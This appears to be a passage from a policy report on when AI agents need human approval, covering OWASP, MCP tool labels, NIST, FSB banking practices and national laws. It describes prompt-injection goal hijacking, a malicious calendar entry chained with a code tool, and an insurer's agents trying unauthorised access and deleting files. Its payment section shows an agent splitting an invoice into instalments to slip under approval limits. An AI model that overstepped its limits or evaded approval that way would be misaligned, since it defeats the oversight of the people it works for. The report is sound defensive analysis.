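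OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on recorded incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify, and the rest mainly on a community vote. Its advice on approval hardly changed. Citadelo's own checklist is more concrete than OWASP's 2025 text and includes confirmation before sending, deleting, paying, deploying code or changing permissions.

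The new ranking is decent evidence that agents with too much freedom cause real damage. It is weaker evidence for approval, because an incident counts as excessive agency whichever of the three causes was responsible. A stronger argument for approval is OWASP's view, as Citadelo reports it, that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that developers should design systems on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed. An approval step outside the model can still stop the harmful action when that happens, provided the person notices the problem.

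### The separate list for agents

OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?* Two of the list's entries call for approval.

The first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", concerns malicious content that changes what an agent is trying to do. In its summary of the remedies, the security company Aikido includes human approval for high-impact actions and for changes of goal. A change of goal is an unusual approval trigger because it isn't an action. Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip reads a web page and starts looking for flights to Madrid. Asking the user at this point would expose the problem well before the payment. Detecting the change is hard, because a model misled by planted text may not detect that its goal is different, and ordinary software would register only another flight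 search.

The second entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers agents that use permitted tools unsafely. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, another vendor's summary, lists additional approval for "destructive or high-impact actions" among the remedies, along with authorisation checks that don't depend on the agent's reasoning. Aikido points out that misuse can also come from an unexpected sequence of tools, which approval for single actions may miss.

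Both lists are voluntary guidance. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the 2026 list for language-model applications had passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, which shows interest but not use. CyberSaint reports that security teams use the two lists to test AI systems and to document risks for auditors and boards. Google's advice to app developers is a clearer sign of uptake. In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google adopts OWASP's term "excessive agency" and asks for human approval of "all high-impact operations".

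### Refusing a tool call under the Model Context Protocol

Under MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching or editing a company's customer records. The client is the part of the agent's application that fetches the list of tools and sends the model's calls to the server. A client-side approval step comes after the model chooses a tool and before the client sends the call to the server.

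The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), whose current revision dates from 28 July 2026, says a human "SHOULD always" be in the loop and able to deny a tool call. Applications should show users which tools the model can reach, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts. Clients should also display a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent leaks. If an agent includes a passport number in a request for a weather forecast, a user who sees "Get weather?" without the inputs has no reason to stop it.

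These passages don't specify how often a client should ask for approval. Letting users deny a call could mean showing a prompt before each call or providing a stop button that they rarely use. One passage recommends confirmation "for operations" in general, and another recommends it only for "sensitive operations", without defining "sensitive" or giving examples.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows a convention from internet standards that gives certain words a defined meaning when they are capitalized. "MUST" is an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" lets a developer do otherwise for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The MCP overview states that applications must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, so it doesn't carry the defined meaning. According to the same page, the protocol can't enforce consent. A developer with a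 good reason can therefore build an agent that runs overnight without asking anyone for approval, and still conform to the specification.

The July revision makes it easier to wait for a person's approval. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a new pattern in which a server answers a call by requesting more information, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Developers had commonly kept a paused process open while someone decided, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation. Now the server can end the exchange, and any copy of the server can resume the task when the answer arrives, which is useful when the approver is away.

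A server for customer records could use this pattern to request confirmation before deleting a customer, even when the client doesn't. That would put the approval step inside the tool, as OWASP recommends. But the server depends on the client to pass the request to a person, and a badly designed client could have the model answer it.

### Four labels on a tool

A client needs a way to tell which tool calls to ask the user about. Since March 2025, MCP has let a server attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. The meanings below come from *Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for programmers, and the uses come from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

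| Label | Meaning if true | What a client assumes if the label is missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | It may change something | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | It may | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | It may have one | Retry after a failure |
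| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside parties, as a web search does | It does | Check the results for planted instructions |

The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might delete things and reach strangers.

"Destructive" is narrower than "irreversible". An email tool adds a message to someone's inbox and deletes nothing, so its developer could truthfully mark it as non-destructive. The same is true of a tool that makes payments. A client that asks for approval only before using destructive tools would let both run. It could catch them by also asking before using any open-world tool that isn't read-only. No label shows how high the stakes are, so a tool that deletes test data and one that deletes patient records can have identical labels.

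### Deciding whether to ask before deleting a record

Sample labels in the MCP toolkit for Nuxt, a web framework, mark a delete tool as destructive and idempotent, but neither read-only nor open-world. Suppose an employee asks an agent to clean up duplicate customer entries, and the company's own server offers a tool called "delete record" with these labels. A sensible client could proceed as follows:

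1. It fetches the list of tools and their labels from the server.
2. The model chooses "delete record" and supplies customer number 4821.
3. The client checks whether it trusts the server. It does, because the company runs it.
4. The tool isn't read-only, so the client can't skip the confirmation. Because the tool is destructive, the client shows a warning with the customer's number and, if it has it, the name.
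5. The employee compares the entry with its duplicate and approves, and the client sends the call.

The idempotent label matters if the connection breaks before the result comes back, because under the July revision the client must then issue the call again as a new request. Deleting customer 4821 twice has the same effect as deleting the customer once, so the client can retry without a second approval. If a payment tool's author wrongly labelled it idempotent, a retry could pay a supplier twice on one approval.

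### When the label is wrong

Now suppose the tool's author has marked "delete record" as read-only. The client trusts the server, reads the label and skips the confirmation. The record is gone, and the employee never saw a request. The outcome depends on both the label and the client's trust in the server:

| Label on "delete record" | Client trusts the server | Client doesn't trust the server |
|---|---|---|
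| Correct | Asks | Asks |
| Missing | Asks | Asks |
| Wrongly marked read-only | Deletes without asking | Asks |

The right-hand column assumes that the client follows the specification, which requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If the client ignores untrusted labels and uses the pessimistic assumptions instead, the server's author gains nothing by lying. A wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one only when the client believes it.

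However, the specification lets each client decide which servers to trust. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such a client would accept the labels on a malicious server that someone installed from the internet. Trusted authors also make mistakes. One might mark a delete tool as non-destructive because it moves records to a recycle bin, without knowing that another program empties the bin every night.

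This problem came up when the labels were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers entirely. The final specification calls every label a hint and lets clients decide how much weight to give it. Hosmer's rule would be safer, but a client would have to ask for approval of every harmless search on an unfamiliar server, and its user would soon stop reading the requests.

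The blog recommends sandboxes and network controls wherever a developer needs a guarantee. For customer records, the equivalent is a database account that can't delete anything, so any attempt to delete records fails no matter how the tool is labelled.

### Risks that come from combining tools

Accurate labels can still mislead, because a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use. A tool that searches email is fairly safe by itself but dangerous if the agent can also use one that sends data out. The blog uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for essentially the same combination of abilities that Meta's Rule of Two restricts. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Users often connect servers from several authors in one session, and none of those authors can know what the others' tools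 do.

A client could apply stricter approval rules once the agent has read outside content, as in Google's proposed policy engine. But the four labels don't give the client all the information it needs, because none of them identifies tools that read private data. In March 2026, five proposals for new labels or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The July revision lists no changes to the labels. The Model Context Protocol group that reviews the labels still considers how they relate to human approval an open question.

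### How far agent software uses the labels

Confirmation prompts are the most common use of the labels. In *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Vaughan (2026) describes how Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, uses the labels when deciding whether to ask for confirmation. Vaughan also warns of security gaps that users have to close with their own settings.

Tool suppliers have a commercial reason to add labels. StackOne, which provides ready-made tools for agents, began labelling all of them in July 2026. Without labels, customers had to approve every call or block every change, according to StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026). The company now assigns each action a category, such as "read" or "delete", and software derives the labels from the category. This saves effort and keeps the labels consistent, but one wrong category can make several labels wrong.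 StackOne names Claude, ChatGPT Enterprise, Glean and Copilot as agents that can use the labels to decide which actions need human approval.

In March, the MCP blog reported that uptake of the labels was uneven. Many servers had none, and clients differed in how strictly they applied the pessimistic assumptions. No client displayed the labels in its approval requests, so users asked to approve a tool weren't told if its author had marked it destructive. About 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode, a simpler safeguard.

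The blog attributes some of this to disagreement among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents think confirmations slow agents down and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want additional labels. A sandbox protects better than confirmations when an agent edits code on an isolated machine, but it's little help to a company whose agent has to change real customer records.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

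NIST is preparing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology. The overlays listed in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* include one for single agents and another for several agents working together. An overlay could in principle turn "a person approves high-impact actions" into a control that organisations implement and assess like any other.

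NIST had not published a draft of either agent overlay when it updated the project's page on 20 October 2026. In that update, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, following an executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The only overlay text on the page is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications. In its short descriptions of the planned agent overlays, NIST says agents work with limited human supervision but does not name any action that needs approval.

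NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it aims to foster industry-led technical standards, and NIST's part includes hosting meetings and looking for gaps. Detailed approval rules may therefore come from groups like the one reviewing MCP's labels.

Another NIST publication, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), continues a blog series on identity, authentication and authorisation. These determine which agent is making a request and what it has permission to do. Human approval is a further step, because an agent with permission to delete customer records may still need a person's consent to delete a particular record.

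### Standards in contracts and audits

OWASP's lists and the MCP specification are not legally binding by themselves, but a contract can make them so. A customer could require a supplier's agent to follow OWASP's advice on excessive agency, and the supplier would then be in breach if the agent deleted documents without approval. The two sides might still disagree about whether another action was "high-impact", so the customer would do better to list in the contract which actions need approval.

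A contract clause requiring conformity with MCP would achieve much less, because a client can conform without asking for approval. The customer would also have to require the supplier to treat the specification's "should" as "must". Certification would have the same weakness. An assessor could fail a client that trusts labels from untrusted servers, but would have trouble failing one whose developer had a good reason to leave out confirmations.

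A NIST overlay might have more practical effect, even without creating a new legal duty. NIST points out that many organisations already use the SP 800-53 controls and have procedures for assessing whether they work. If an agent overlay included human approval, those organisations could check it with their existing procedures, but NIST would first need to specify which actions require approval.

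## The Financial Stability Board's practices for banks and other financial firms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in its guidance for financial firms, lists payment size as a trigger for human approval, along with triggers for other kinds of action. Payment size gives banks at least one easy measure of "high-impact", a term that is hard to define for agents in general.

The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and of the international bodies that set financial standards. Its chair reports to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies. In August 2026, Bailey (2026) warned them in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets were still vulnerable to a disorderly correction. Under the FSB's charter, its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

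National supervisors have reason to pay attention to the practices, partly because some of them helped to write them. Ho Hern Shin, who led the work on AI, is deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*. The practices are also likely to influence supervision because they bring together expectations already emerging among major regulators, according to the law firm Skadden's analysis, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Although the practices are not binding, a supervisor could ask a bank why it departs from them.

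The FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for consultation on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft offers a "menu" of 12 practices for all types of AI. Large firms, and those that use AI in critical functions, may need to do more than small firms with low-risk uses.

### Six forms of human oversight

Sound Practice 10 calls for human oversight that suits each use of AI, given its risk, autonomy, complexity, explainability and materiality, meaning how much it matters to the firm. The June draft describes six common forms:

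| Form | What people do | Example | Does the action wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Health insurance claims | Yes |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that helps with monitoring | Automated alerts about performance | Not usually |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff | Only in the cases it passes on |
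| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Highly autonomous AI, such as agents | If the limits require it |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or reduce what it can do | Shutting down algorithmic trading | No |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's decisions | A customer disputes a refused loan | No |

Only the first form requires approval for every action. The six cyber security agencies, by contrast, used the heading "Human in the loop" for advice about high-impact actions. A bank and a supplier that agree to keep "a human in the loop" should therefore write down which actions need approval.

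The list has no separate name for requiring approval for only some actions. Human-in-command comes closest, because the people who set an agent's limits can decide which actions need approval. A firm can also switch between forms of oversight, and the FSB suggests defining triggers for this based on performance or users' requests. For example, a bank could let an agent answer routine questions by itself but have staff approve every reply once its error rate passed 1%.

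In its draft, the FSB describes oversight as meaningful only if the overseers have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. If a bank judges reviewers by how many requests they clear in an hour, they have less incentive to intervene, because someone who spends ten minutes on a suspicious payment will look slow. The FSB proposes rewarding the quality of oversight decisions instead, to prevent automation bias. It also wants staff who didn't help build a system to monitor it after deployment.

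### High-risk actions and steps outside the agent's scope

The June draft suggests that firms define which actions agents are prohibited from taking and which need human approval. It suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope a person originally gave the agent. It leaves each firm to decide which actions are high-risk.

The scope trigger can catch actions that look harmless. Suppose a bank has an agent match suppliers' invoices with its orders, and the agent tries to open customers' loan records. Many lists of triggers would not cover this, because reading a file changes nothing. The scope trigger would, because loan records have nothing to do with matching invoices. Singapore's checkpoint for atypical behaviour might also catch the action, but only once the bank had a record of what was normal, whereas a defined scope works from the agent's first day.

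The wording of the scope affects what the agent may do. "Handle supplier invoices" could include changing the account number the bank holds for a supplier, which is what a fraudster would want. "Match invoices with orders, and do not change supplier records" is safer. The FSB also recommends recording the tools and data an agent uses at intermediate steps, since these may show that it is drifting beyond its task.

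A case study from a large life insurer shows why software has to enforce an agent's written scope. In testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

### Approving payments above a set value

The June draft recommends further controls on agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. Firms can also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment. They should keep a record of the agent's transactions.

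Dual authorisation normally requires two people to agree. The agent shouldn't count as one of them, because that would leave only one human check. If each approver notices 70% of wrong payments and they judge independently, together they notice 91%. But if the second approver sees the first one's signature and assumes the checking is done, the figure may stay close to 70%. A bank could reduce this problem by hiding the first decision until the second person has decided.

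The FSB lets each firm set the amount above which a payment needs approval. Suppose a bank lets an agent make supplier payments of up to €10,000 without approval, requires one approval for payments up to €50,000, and requires two for anything larger. In a month the agent makes 940 payments in the lowest band, 50 in the middle and 10 at the top, so staff give 70 approvals, which is manageable. But if the small payments average €2,000, the agent pays out €1.88 million without approval. The threshold limits the loss from one wrong unapproved payment to €10,000, but an agent that repeats an error could lose more.

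Suppose a €60,000 invoice arrives. Paying it at once would require two approvals, but the agent could pay it in eight instalments of €7,500 without any. It might do this innocently, because the invoice lists eight deliveries. It might also do it because both approvers are on holiday and it is looking for another way to finish its task, or because a fraudster planted an instruction in the invoice.

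The June draft's advice on payments doesn't address splitting. It refers to "transactions above a certain value", and none of the eight instalments is above the value. The record of transactions would reveal the pattern, but only after the money had gone. The bank could close most of the gap by also limiting the totals that the agent can pay without approval:

| Limits on payments without approval | Eight instalments to one account | Eight instalments to eight accounts |
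|---|---|---|
| €10,000 per payment | All go through: €60,000 | All go through: €60,000 |
| The same, plus €10,000 per account in 30 days | One goes through: €7,500 | All go through: €60,000 |
| Both of these, plus €120,000 a day in total | One goes through: €7,500 | Three go through: €22,500 |

The daily limit has to leave room for ordinary business. The small payments average about €94,000 a day over 20 working days, so on an average day the fourth instalment would take the total past €120,000. On a quiet day, all eight instalments could go through. A payroll agent like Terminal 3's can have a much tighter limit on its total.

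Having a person execute every payment would cover the eight instalments whatever their size, but also the other 940 small payments, which could cause approval fatigue. A bank might sensibly reserve this control for customers' money and use thresholds for its own bills.

### What respondents wanted

The consultation closed on 22 July 2026. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 published responses, from banks such as UBS, the card networks Visa and Mastercard, trade associations, technology firms and individuals. Singapore's IMDA also responded.

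The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, welcomed the consultation but wanted the text to remain based on principles and proportionate to risk. It did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive. This concern is reasonable for payment thresholds. If a case study described a bank that requires two approvals above €50,000, a supervisor elsewhere might start to treat that threshold as a minimum standard, even for a firm whose ordinary invoices are ten times as large.

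The industry was not hostile to the draft as a whole. JPMorganChase described itself as strongly aligned with the FSB's approach.

Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had the opposite objection. It argued that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose which practices to adopt, so the document might validate what they already did. The value threshold illustrates the problem, since a bank can set it as high as €10 million and still say it has one.

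Stephen T, an individual respondent, wanted controls that an examiner could check, such as a test of how quickly a firm can deactivate a high-risk agent, with a target time between the decision and full deactivation. The response quotes the draft's statement that overriding an agent's actions or repairing their effects "can be difficult or impossible". That supports testing shutdowns, but it supports approval beforehand even more strongly, because stopping an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already made.

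### The final version of October 2026

In the final version, the FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. It also calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports both changes. The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of the consultation feedback, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

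The June draft had already mentioned approval for high-risk actions, but as one of "some steps that financial institutions take". If Reuters' "should" reflects the wording of the final text, the FSB has moved from describing what some firms do to recommending it. The word "clear" also matters, because two employees could disagree about which payments are "high-risk", whereas software could apply a trigger such as "payments above €10,000, or to an account the bank has not paid before".

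This partly meets both sides' objections. Firms have to make their triggers clear, which gives an examiner something to check, but they still choose the triggers. DIGIT reports that the practices remain voluntary and adaptable to a firm's size and risks. The GFMA therefore kept the flexibility it wanted, though the June draft had offered that too. Better Markets' objection still applies, because a firm can set a clear trigger that is far too high.

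The FSB also removed a line from the June draft about treating agents as "synthetic employees". It had suggested there that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents as they used more agents. In the final version, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

A new employee gets an identity, a manager and limited access, and loses that access on leaving. These measures are sensible for an agent too, but the comparison with employees is a poor guide to approval. An employee who splits an invoice to avoid a payment limit usually knows that this defeats the purpose of the limit, whereas an agent might treat the limit as just another obstacle to getting the invoice paid. A bank that gave an agent the same €10,000 limit as a junior accountant would be assuming that the agent understands the limit's purpose,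 which it may not.

### More actions than people can watch

In its June draft, the FSB accepts that continuous human monitoring of agents does not scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB expects AI-in-the-loop monitoring to become warranted as firms use more agents, with AI systems alerting people when performance falls or an agent goes outside its set limits.

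If a bank runs 200 agents that each take 300 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action, checking them all takes 500 hours, or the full working day of about 63 people. If only 1% of the actions meet an approval trigger, checking those takes five hours. Good triggers therefore make human approval practical, but they leave 59,400 actions a day monitored only by software.

The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which their international organisation, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge". The FSB says that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. This accountability gives a bank a reason to test its monitoring systems, but it doesn't help employees notice what those systems miss.

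The draft also recommends investigating approvers who consistently accept an agent's recommendations without changes. As with IMDA's override rate, a high approval rate may mean only that the agent is usually right.

Staff can also make fewer decisions by approving rules instead of individual actions. In one of the FSB's case studies, a bank's staff approve every fraud rule that an agent proposes. If the agent proposed blocking transfers above €2,000 to accounts less than a week old, a single approval could affect thousands of transfers. Staff can first test the rule on last month's transactions to see how many honest customers it would have blocked. They need to check it carefully, because the bank will repeat any mistake until someone changes the rule. Customers whose transfers the bank wrongly blocks also need a way to appeal, a form of oversight the FSB calls contestability.

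### Early uptake

The case studies come from firms' own practice, so they show that some financial firms required approval before the FSB published its advice, but not that anyone has adopted the practices since. JPMorganChase's support is also weak evidence of adoption. In August, Skadden advised financial firms to compare their governance with the draft, which suggests that at least some lawyers expect supervisors to take it seriously.

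The Bank of Japan announced the final version a day after publication, in *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*, but the announcement doesn't make the practices a condition of supervision. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority issued its own expectations in November, and its main concern is also agents that move money or initiate transactions.

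## Whether any law requires approval of particular agent actions

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine a firm or withdraw its licence, so its expectations for AI agents have more force than the Financial Stability Board's practices. But press and legal accounts of those expectations don't mention a list of actions that need approval. A few laws require a person to approve a particular action, such as an electronic payment. Most of these laws are older than today's AI agents, and they apply whether or not an agent is involved.

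### What the FCA expects

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) came out on 24 November and covers financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that once an agent starts moving money or arranging loans, the company behind it must work out whether it needs FCA authorisation, which is a licence to do regulated business. This is separate from a customer's approval of a payment, and a licensed firm could still run an agent that pays without asking the customer.

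The FCA largely lets firms decide how approval works. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms have to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have given the agent. The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. A firm therefore doesn't have to request approval for every payment, though it would struggle to defend an agent with neither approvals nor limits.

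Banks also have to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. Suppose a customer's personal agent tells the bank to pay a builder £900. Albu says the bank should know how to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. A cautious bank might ask the customer to confirm the payment in the bank's own app, because an agent's message that the customer agreed proves little.

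Compliance vendors are turning these expectations into specific controls. Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance* recommends setting thresholds above which a person must approve an action, and deciding which instructions need a second confirmation. A bank that ignored the vendor's advice would not be breaking an FCA rule.

The FCA may set more detailed expectations. In October it published examples of good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn partly from its supervision of firms. It also plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The part on delegated authority is most likely to affect approval, since it concerns what an agent may do without checking with the customer.

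The FCA's thinking also draws on the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that it commissioned and published in July 2026. The review has five levels of autonomy, with the same names for the human's role as Feng and colleagues' scale. The law firm HSF Kramer gives the review's example of the "approver" level, in which AI prepares an application or a transfer and a person signs it off. According to *Report issued by the Mills Review*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, firms have to decide whether a person approves actions beforehand, supervises the work as it happens or reviews exceptions. The review recommended no new rulebook for AI because it found the existing framework sound.

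### When a missing approval step could breach UK rules

Two existing sets of rules could make a firm responsible for leaving out an approval step. The Consumer Duty requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. The senior managers regime makes named executives responsible for parts of the business. An FCA official, Rusu, said in December 2025 that the regulator would apply both sets of rules to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

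Suppose a bank offers an agent that will "optimise your savings". The agent moves £8,000 from a customer's current account into one that pays better interest but locks the money away for a year, and the customer then can't pay the rent. In this example, no rule requires the bank to ask before moving savings. The FCA could still ask whether the bank should have foreseen the harm, especially if the agent had overlooked upcoming bills in testing, and whether a customer would understand from "optimise your savings" that the agent might lock up their money.

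An approval request showing the amount and the one-year term would probably have prevented this. A rule limiting the agent to instant-access accounts might also have prevented it, as might a week in which the customer could reverse the transfer. The Consumer Duty doesn't require the bank to choose approval over the other two, but a bank that used none of the three would have a weak defence.

The executive in charge could also be held accountable. In a passage quoted by Policy Authority, the FCA says it expects senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their area and to oversee it effectively. An executive who launched the agent despite staff warnings about the missing approval step would struggle to show that they had taken such steps. It would be much easier for an executive who had tested the agent and recorded why a spending limit was enough. According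 to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review also calls for firms to have evidence of how managers meet this standard.

The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, whether the firm builds the agent or a supplier provides it.

For now, few UK financial firms use agents that could cause this kind of harm. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results of a Bank of England and FCA survey of 105 firms. Of these, 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. For each sensitive activity, such as initiating payments or executing trades, no more than 9% used agents or planned to within a year. The regulators cautioned that the findings describe only the firms that took part.

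Outside finance, the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators have joined the FCA in applying existing law to personal agents. The four issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through their cooperation forum, the DRCF, on 30 October and wrote to ministers on 16 November. They wrote that they expect agents to leave users in control, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which relies on two other published accounts of the letter. "In control" could mean approving each purchase or having a stop button.

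### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, so it is not a general requirement for approval. Systems count as high-risk mainly because of what they are for, such as screening job applicants or assessing loan applications. An agent that books travel or organises a company's files is not normally high-risk, even if it deletes a database by mistake.

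The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The developer has to design the system to allow this, and the organisation using it has to assign competent people to oversee it. An employer could meet these requirements without having someone approve each rejection letter, provided its staff can effectively oversee and override the system.

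The Act's closest equivalent to an approval rule covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is similar to dual authorisation at a bank, except that EU law specifies the action and the number of approvers.

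The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An employer whose hiring agent rejects applicants in December 2026 therefore isn't yet in breach of Article 14.

Other EU laws already apply, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision. EU data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come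 from someone with the authority to change the outcome. Article 22 would therefore still apply if an employee approved every automated refusal without reading it.

The clearest approval requirement is in EU payments law. When someone pays online, the second Payment Services Directive generally requires the bank to verify the payer's identity using two independent kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The check must be tied to the amount and the payee, so approval of a €54 payment to an airline can't be used for a different amount or payee.

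On the Lisbon trip, the user's bank would normally have to carry out this check before paying €540 for the flight, however the agent was designed. Banks can skip the check for some payments of up to €500 that they assess as low-risk, and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. If the user has authorised a company in advance to take later payments, those may not need a fresh check either. The rule protects the bank account well but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the flight is on the right day.

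### China

China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued the country's main text on agents, the *Implementation Opinions*, on 8 May 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) presents the document to the public. The Opinions promote agents as well as regulating them. They give priority to 19 areas of use, including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking, according to the University of Hong Kong's note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026).

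A Chinese commentary, Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026), explains why the government acted. Agents operate computers directly and need extensive permissions, so their failures can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. Its examples are mistaken automated trades, badly dispatched equipment and leaks of private data. The commentary describes the safety measures as product rules, risk prevention, better governance and industry self-discipline. These tasks for officials and companies are too broad for a developer to determine which actions should require confirmation.

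"Opinions" of this kind normally set policy without creating penalties of their own. Officials can still use them to guide standards, funding and inspections, so Chinese companies have a practical reason to comply. On 1 July the national standards committee for information security also issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The government's work plan for 2026 also included AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

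China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, lets people refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a company made it solely by automated means. It also requires companies to get a person's separate consent before processing sensitive information, such as medical or financial data. But consenting to the use of data is different from approving an action. Someone who has agreed to let an agent use their bank details hasn't necessarily approved a payment it makes later.

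### The United States

American contract law accepted unapproved actions by software long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers programs that act without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody looked at the terms. In OpenAI's cheesecake example, the user might therefore have to pay for the plane ticket to Japan without having approved it.

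The same model law gives sellers a reason to include a confirmation step. Under certain conditions, a shopper who makes an error while dealing with a seller's automated system can cancel if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, a person who types "100" instead of "10" on a website with no confirmation page could cancel. The rule covers the individual's own errors, so it may not help someone whose agent ordered 100.

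Federal rules on electronic transfers limit what a bank customer can lose to an unauthorised payment. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means to access the account, so a customer who gives an agent their login may struggle to argue that they never approved a payment. The rules were written with human fraudsters and relatives in mind, and it isn't clear how they apply to software that follows instructions badly.

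California's privacy regulations don't require human approval of significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, but they give businesses an incentive to have it. The regulations, approved in 2025, give people rights when a business lets technology replace human decision-making in these cases, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A business can stay outside those rules by involving a person who knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

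### How voluntary guidance gains force

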